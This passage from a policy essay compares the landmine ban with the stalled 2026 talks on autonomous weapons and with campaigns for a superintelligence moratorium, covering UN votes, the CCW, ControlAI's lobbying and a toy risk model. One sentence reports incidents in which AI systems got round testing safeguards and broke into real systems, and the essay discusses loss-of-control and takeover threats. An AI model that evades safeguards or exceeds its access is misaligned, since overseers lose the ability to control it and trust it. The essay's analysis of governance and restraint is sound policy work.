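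| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | – |

The small changes from vote to vote mean little, because they depend partly on which states are present. In 2024, for example, Botswana, Grenada and three other states voted yes in the full Assembly but had not done so in the committee.

A yes vote also doesn't oblige a government to give up anything. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to every state, and the 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The lack of obligation is probably why the resolutions get about 65 more votes than a treaty does.

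No state voted against the UN's landmine resolution of December 1996, although Russia, China and the United States had no intention of accepting a ban soon. Some governments vote against resolutions on autonomous weapons even when these only ask for talks. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the five that did so in 2023. China, Israel and Türkiye were among those that abstained.

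### The CCW talks of 2026

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. In early September, nearly 130 countries in the CCW's expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). But the head of Stop Killer Robots, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

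The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. It comes from the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies describe the outcome in much the same way.

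Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed the seven countries' proposal, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Delegates in the corridors said the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The majority kept making concessions through Friday night. It replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By about 3:30, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

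The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They did not settle whether it will be binding, so the rules could turn out to be optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia was the most visible opponent, but CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names the United States and Israel. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that it could look disappointing. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years", as quoted in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

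### Did passing one third start a cascade?

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign against autonomous weapons not to leave the CCW, partly because they considered 30 supporting states too few. They relied on Finnemore and Sikkink's hypothesis that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before one-third of states adopt it. The campaign has since passed that level of support, so it can be compared with the earlier campaigns.

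| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support when a government called talks outside the CCW | 34 states (18%) | 25 states (13%) | No such talks yet, with 98 states (51%) in favour |
| Growth in support | 4 to 122 in 40 months | 8 to 94 in 27 months | 30 to 98 in about 80 months |
| New states per month | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.9 |

The first row is evidence against the advice to wait. Norway called its conference on cluster munitions with fewer supporters than the autonomous weapons campaign already had in 2020. A government willing to lead seems to have mattered more than the number of supporters.

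Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons has spread widely but slowly. Without good counts for every year, we can't tell whether it sped up after a third of governments had backed the treaty. The war in Ukraine and the rapid progress of AI could also have persuaded many governments at once, without any of them imitating the others.

The current total of 98 states is almost the same as the 97 that endorsed the Brussels Declaration on landmines in June 1997. Six months later, 122 states signed a treaty. The governments in Brussels already had an Austrian draft and a signing date, while the 98 have neither, so governments that want to join them have no treaty to sign.

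The hold-outs show no sign of giving way. Votes against the UN resolution rose from three in 2024 to six in 2025, and the two or three governments that matter most in Geneva conceded nothing of substance. In terms of the threshold model, it looks as if most states would lose little by joining and a few would lose so much that they would stay out however many others joined. Peer pressure may well have worked on the first group, but it has not moved Russia, Israel or the United States.

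### Value, definition, victims or forum?

The consensus rule is the immediate reason the CCW did not open negotiations. If all 98 supporters belong to the convention, they make up 77% of its 128 members, more than the two-thirds that could have carried a vote in the Ottawa process. But the rule blocks a proposal only if a member objects, and in 1995 the CCW banned blinding lasers by consensus because no member cared enough about the weapon to do so.

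The military value of autonomous weapons explains which states object to restricting them. These weapons need fewer soldiers and react faster than a human operator can. They also keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, an advantage that must look more valuable after several years of drone warfare in Ukraine. The Associated Press describes Russia and the United States as leading developers that want fewer restrictions. That description doesn't depend on how they voted, so it avoids the circular reasoning that weakened the argument about landmines. The explanation doesn't fit China as well, since China is also a leading developer but has been less obstructive. In 2018 it hinted that it could accept a ban on using the weapons, though not on developing them.

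The difficulty of defining the weapons is a weaker explanation for what happened in November. The expert group had agreed on a definition two months earlier, and Russia's last objections were to negotiating at all. But arguments about terms took up much of the previous decade and gave reluctant governments a respectable way to delay. The definition would matter again under a treaty, because someone would have to check whether a given drone complied.

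The lack of visible victims has probably weakened public pressure, especially in the democracies that led earlier campaigns. Victims may not become more visible as the weapons spread. A surgeon who treats a mine victim knows what caused the injury, but nobody can tell from a wound whether a person or a program chose the target. Even visible victims may not be enough, since American campaigners had many photographs of mine victims in 1996 and their government still refused to join the ban. More victims might prompt a government to take the lead sooner, but would probably not change Russia's position.

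None of this explains why the 98 states are still negotiating in the CCW, since any of them could invite the others to a separate conference. One likely reason is that a treaty without the main developers would achieve less than the landmine ban did. Much of the harm from mines occurred in countries such as Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, which could reduce it by joining the ban. The harm from autonomous weapons would come largely from the armies of states that stayed out. European governments that depend on American protection may also not want to lead a campaign against American weapons.

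Løvold thinks serious supporters will now have to go elsewhere. Several of the seven countries that made the November proposal have done this before, including Austria and Belgium, which helped lead the landmine ban. If one of them calls a conference and most of the 98 come, the forum was the main obstacle to a treaty, though probably not to restraint by Russia or the United States. If only thirty or forty come, much of the support counted in Geneva was never very firm.

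## What each explanation predicts for restraint on AI development

A treaty on autonomous weapons would limit how armies use AI. Some campaigners want governments to go further and limit which AI systems anyone may build. They want a moratorium on superintelligence, which they fear nobody could control, but would keep narrower tools legal, such as AI for medical research. Some of them hope one country's moratorium will lead to others and eventually to a treaty, much as Belgium's 1995 landmine law preceded the Mine Ban Treaty.

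### Who has proposed restraint

The best-known appeal is a short statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, counted more than 50,000 signatures within weeks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. They signed as individuals, so the statement committed no government to anything.

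*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, and the paper admits that the political will does not yet exist.

Other campaigners start with national law. The non-profit ControlAI drafted a British bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban "as a first step toward an international agreement". Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in 2026. The bill would create new criminal offences and require the government to seek a global ban, according to Out-Law's legal news report *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. But it is a private member's bill, and those rarely become law.

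Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar bill in the US Congress on 3 September 2026 (Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and would punish violations with up to twenty years in prison. The bill would make it US policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere. According to Out-Law, it has little chance in a Republican Congress.

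### Which precedents they cite

These campaigners mostly appeal to treaties other than the landmine ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, cites nuclear non-proliferation. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft treaty, adds the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The speaker claims only that these precedents show states have done similar things to some extent, not that a ban on superintelligence would be routine.

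The landmine ban comes up more often in debates about where to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2022) cited it when arguing for leaving the CCW, and the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026) presents the Ottawa process as a way around the consensus rule.

Rutherford noted that major powers wanted the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A campaign that relies on those precedents is therefore planning to win over the major powers, while the Ottawa process showed what other states could do without them. Supporters of a superintelligence ban may have good reason to prefer the older treaties as models, because AI differs from landmines in most of the ways that mattered to the landmine ban.

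### How the two cases compare

| | Antipersonnel landmines | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to key states | Small for most armies, large for a few with hostile borders | Potentially huge, in income and military power |
| Critical states | More than fifty countries had made the weapon | The United States and China, plus a few suppliers of chips |
| Clarity of the banned thing | An object with a short definition | A level of ability, which each proposal defines differently |
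| Visible victims | Tens of thousands of amputees | None yet from a loss of control |
| Substitutes | Sensors, artillery and hand-fired charges | Narrower AI, for some purposes |
| Verification | Light, with no routine inspections | Essential, and easier for data centres than for research |

Definitions are a bigger problem than the table suggests. *An International Agreement* defines superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The British bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can get round or overpower the authorities. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A court could well decide that some systems already on sale meet the American definition. The British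 one might not apply until a system could defeat the police and the army, which regulators would not want to test.

Both bills deal with this by restricting what comes before superintelligence. The British bill would monitor and limit precursors, and the American one would pause advanced development generally. Such rules are easier to check, but they make states give up more. The landmine campaigners did not face this trade-off, because a total ban was the clearest rule and most armies could do without mines.

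Campaigners for AI restraint also have no equivalent of the landmine victims treated in Red Cross hospitals. They can point to alarming incidents, such as those mentioned in a call from twenty governments in September 2026, in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real systems. But superintelligence has no victims yet, and by the time it does, a ban might be too late. Governments did ban blinding lasers before the weapon had harmed many people, though they gave up very little by doing so.

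Verification may be more feasible than it appears. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands supplies, and that Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips. Large data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used free satellite images to track the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But a satellite can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the building or the chips. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make monitoring harder, perhaps impossible within a few years.

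The Mine Ban Treaty could manage without routine inspections partly because a government that secretly kept some mines could do only limited damage, endangering people near them. But if a government secretly built a superintelligence, it might dominate every state that had kept its promise, or lose control of the system and endanger them all.

### Harm that adds up and risk that everyone shares

Suppose five armies each injure 1,000 people a year with mines. If three of them stop, the yearly total falls from 5,000 to 2,000. A state that stops laying mines also makes its own land safer, whatever its neighbours do. Each state that gives up mines therefore does some good, even if most of the world keeps using them.

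The danger from superintelligence would not stay near whoever built it. Suppose that five developers are working on it, and that each has an independent 10% chance of losing control of a system that then threatens everyone. These numbers are invented. The chance that at least one developer loses control is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%.

| What happens | Risk to everyone |
|---|---|
| All five developers continue | 41% |
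| One stops | 34% |
| Three stop | 19% |
| Four stop | 10% |
| All five stop | 0% |
| All five continue, and 150 states without developers sign a ban | 41% |

An AI treaty signed by 150 states would not by itself make anyone safer if none of those states had an AI developer, even though it would have more signatures than the 122 the Mine Ban Treaty had after the ceremony in Ottawa. It could still help indirectly, for example if the signatories stopped supplying chips, refused to host data centres or made it embarrassing for other governments to continue.

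In the example, restraint helps even if not everyone joins. If three of the five developers stop, the risk falls by more than half. That result assumes, among other things, that the risks are independent. If all five use similar methods, so that either every system escapes control or none does, the risk stays at 10% when three of them stop.

The other assumption is that the remaining developers don't change their behaviour. They might hire the staff of those that stopped and rush ahead. If that doubled the risk for each of the remaining two to 20%, the total would be 36%, not much lower than at the start. With fewer competitors, they might instead take more care. If each halved its risk to 5%, the total would be about 10%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but how the remaining developers react could matter as much as how many stop.

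In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses won't solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

### If restraint spreads as a norm

If the cascade explanation is right, states without AI developers should adopt restraints early, since they have little to give up. The United States and China should then face peer pressure and either adopt restraints too or feel obliged to justify refusing.

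Events in the autumn of 2026 looked a little like the start of such a spread. On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a call for control of frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from twenty states and the president of the European Commission. A day later the number of countries was 21 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). That is about 11% of the world's states, not far below the 15% at which Petrova says the landmine ban took off.

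On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten AI companies signed it. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies. The call remains open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026), which may explain why the lists differ.

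A cascade requires new governments to join, but five of the nine countries that signed the Paris Call had already endorsed the September call, so the Paris Call added at most four new governments. Neither the United States nor China signed either text, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions.

The texts also propose much less than a moratorium. The September call would have companies accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and UN members explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". In Paris, developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut their models down, including during training. Stanciuc notes that the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. So if a norm is spreading, it is that companies should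 test powerful AI and keep it under human control. That norm allows a company to build superintelligence as long as it claims to have the system under control.

Weak texts can lead to strong ones, as the Ottawa declaration of October 1996 did. But by then 34 governments had already called for a full ban, and Canada had set a date for signing one. The governments behind the 2026 texts have not called for a ban on superintelligence, and no country has invited them to sign one.

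At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods for verifying risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). In September 2025, the campaign Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) had asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, a deadline that is about to pass.

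The Barbados summit also showed that many countries want more AI. Its final document included a request for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips. States without AI developers may therefore have more to lose than the cascade prediction assumes, if they think a moratorium would keep them permanently behind. The talk on the draft treaty describes how the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar worry by letting states without nuclear weapons use nuclear power. A moratorium on superintelligence might need a comparable promise of access to narrower AI tools.

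### If campaigners have to win each country

If the advocacy explanation is right, restraint should advance where campaigners work hardest and stall where they are absent. ControlAI's lobbying is a useful test because it began at different times in different countries.

ControlAI started approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts. Sixteen months later, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed its statement, according to an assessment lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. About three staff members did this work, and nearly half of the previously uncommitted politicians they met agreed to sign. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliament held several hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices. It has also worked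 in Germany.

The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge a conflict of interest. Still, the figures show that a small group can quickly put a new subject in front of legislators. Before the campaign, only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Rutherford credits NGOs with a similar role in the landmine case, getting the issue onto the agenda.

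But the 125 parliamentarians' statement asks Britain for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not a ban, though it says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the campaign first raised awareness and only later focused on prohibition. The ICBL demanded a total ban from the beginning. In Canada, ControlAI now openly asks for a ban, and more than thirty MPs and senators support its call for Canada to negotiate one, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

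ControlAI has also had little access to ministers. The landmine campaigners won in Canada and South Africa with ministers' help. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and companies or other supporters of the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ControlAI focused mainly on parliament, but ministers would still have heard the industry's case far more often.

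The British government has nevertheless taken up part of the issue. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister's office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) had reported three weeks earlier that Britain wanted to take AI standards to the G20. ControlAI's lobbying may have contributed to the compact, but the AI incidents of 2026 could have prompted it anyway. The compact isn't a ban, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. ControlAI wants a national ban first, leading to a treaty.

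The September call fits the advocacy explanation less well. The assessment describes ControlAI lobbying in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, but Finland and Norway led the call. Of the four lobbied countries, only Canada and Germany were on the first list of signatories. Other campaigners may have been active in Finland and Norway, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but ControlAI's lobbying alone doesn't predict who signed.

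### If governments follow their interests

The state-interest account predicts that governments without AI developers will sign statements that require them to give up little. It also predicts that governments with leading developers will avoid binding limits on their own companies, though they may be willing to restrict what foreigners can do. Researchers can estimate how much each government would give up from where the leading developers, chips and data centres are located, without relying on who signed.

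By that measure the United States and China had the most to lose, and neither signed. American conduct also fits the prediction. According to Miotti, the Trump administration responded to powerful new models from Anthropic in 2026 by setting up voluntary reviews of models before release. It also used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable them. This drastic step limited who could use the models but did not stop American companies from building more powerful ones.

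This explanation also fits Finland's behaviour. Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia, and eight months later it helped lead the call for control of AI. The treaty had limited Finland's own army, while the rules it now wants would mostly affect foreign companies.

Canada and France are a slightly harder case, because both have their own AI companies and still signed the Paris Call. But Cohere and Mistral, their best-known developers, also signed, which suggests that the companies didn't expect to give up much by signing. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed too, although their government did not. A text that required one of these companies to stop training a model would be a better test.

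The state-interest account does not always predict failure. It predicts that the American and Chinese governments would seek a ban, whatever other states thought, if they came to believe that building superintelligence would endanger their own countries.

### The optimists' replies

Miotti's argument depends on this possibility. He writes that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower its security forces and threaten extinction. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement to the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument. It leaves open whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger, but calls an end to the race realistic if they do. In the earlier threshold formula, that belief would raise a state's own benefit from a ban, so it would need less pressure from others.

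A sensible leader could believe in the danger and want everyone to stop, yet still refuse to go first. In the invented example, a government that stops the only developer on its territory reduces its own risk from 41% to 34%, but it may fall behind its rivals. If all five developers stop, the risk falls to zero and nobody falls behind. The supplement therefore calls for monitoring and strict enforcement. For the same reason, a treaty among a few developers might need more trust than one among a hundred countries with no stake in the outcome.

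Leaders may also be harder to convince than generals were about mines. The Red Cross could examine 26 wars to see what mines had achieved, but nobody has a record of what superintelligences do, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Some leaders might accept that the danger is real and conclude that their own country should get there first because it would be more careful. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. Miotti notes that nobody has used one in war since 1945, but nine states have them, and fear of nuclear war has not persuaded those states to give them up. If the danger lies in building superintelligence at all, an agreement among its owners not to use it would come too late.

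Optimists can also argue that the permitted tools would serve as substitutes. In its statement to parliamentarians, ControlAI praises specialized AI for science and medicine and the growth it brings. A country that mainly wants better drugs and public services might therefore lose little from a moratorium. But a country that wants to stay ahead of a military rival can't replace superintelligence with a medical tool, just as an army expecting a massed attack on foot couldn't easily replace its mines. Narrower tools would satisfy that country only if its rival were limited to them too, which again depends on verification. The distinction between permitted and banned systems would also be hard to enforce if developers trained both on the same chips with similar methods.

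A more promising argument is that middle powers could want to lead on AI restraint for the status, which Petrova found smaller states gained by leading the landmine ban while the United States held back. Norway, Canada and South Africa, which all helped bring about the landmine ban, endorsed the September call. Some middle powers could also do more than set an example. The Netherlands signed both declarations, and its government has leverage over AI developers that it never had over armies that laid mines, because the most advanced chips can't be made without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Neither declaration includes a request to use that leverage.

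Leading without the great powers could also be riskier this time. A European government that defied Washington over mines in 1997 did not expect to lose its defence guarantee. A government that tried to block chips for American data centres might expect retaliation, and the export controls on Anthropic's models show that Washington can cut other countries off from American AI. Britain's choice of the G20 avoids a confrontation, since the United States and China are both members. But the G20 works by consensus, which was the problem the Ottawa process had to get round.

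### Observations that would separate the explanations

As with landmines, the informative cases are governments that have something to give up.

| Observation | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| A state with a leading developer bans superintelligence soon after its peers do, with no new incident and no strong campaign at home | Norm cascade |
| National bans follow the arrival of campaigners, while similar countries without a campaign do nothing | Transnational advocacy |
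| The United States and China agree to verified limits while few other states have a ban | State interest |
| A state keeps its ban after a rival pulls ahead | Norm cascade, or advocacy if campaigners kept the ban in place |

None of these tests is perfect. A frightening accident could make many governments act at once, as the September 2001 attacks led many to join the treaty on terrorist financing. That would look like a cascade even if no government had followed another. Campaigners also choose countries where they expect the government to be receptive, so a ban that follows their arrival might have happened without them.

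An agreement between the United States and China could also fit more than one explanation. Both governments might be acting out of self-interest, but see restraint as in their interest because campaigners had persuaded them that superintelligence was dangerous. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to know what officials believed before anyone lobbied them. They can start recording that now, which nobody did systematically for landmines.
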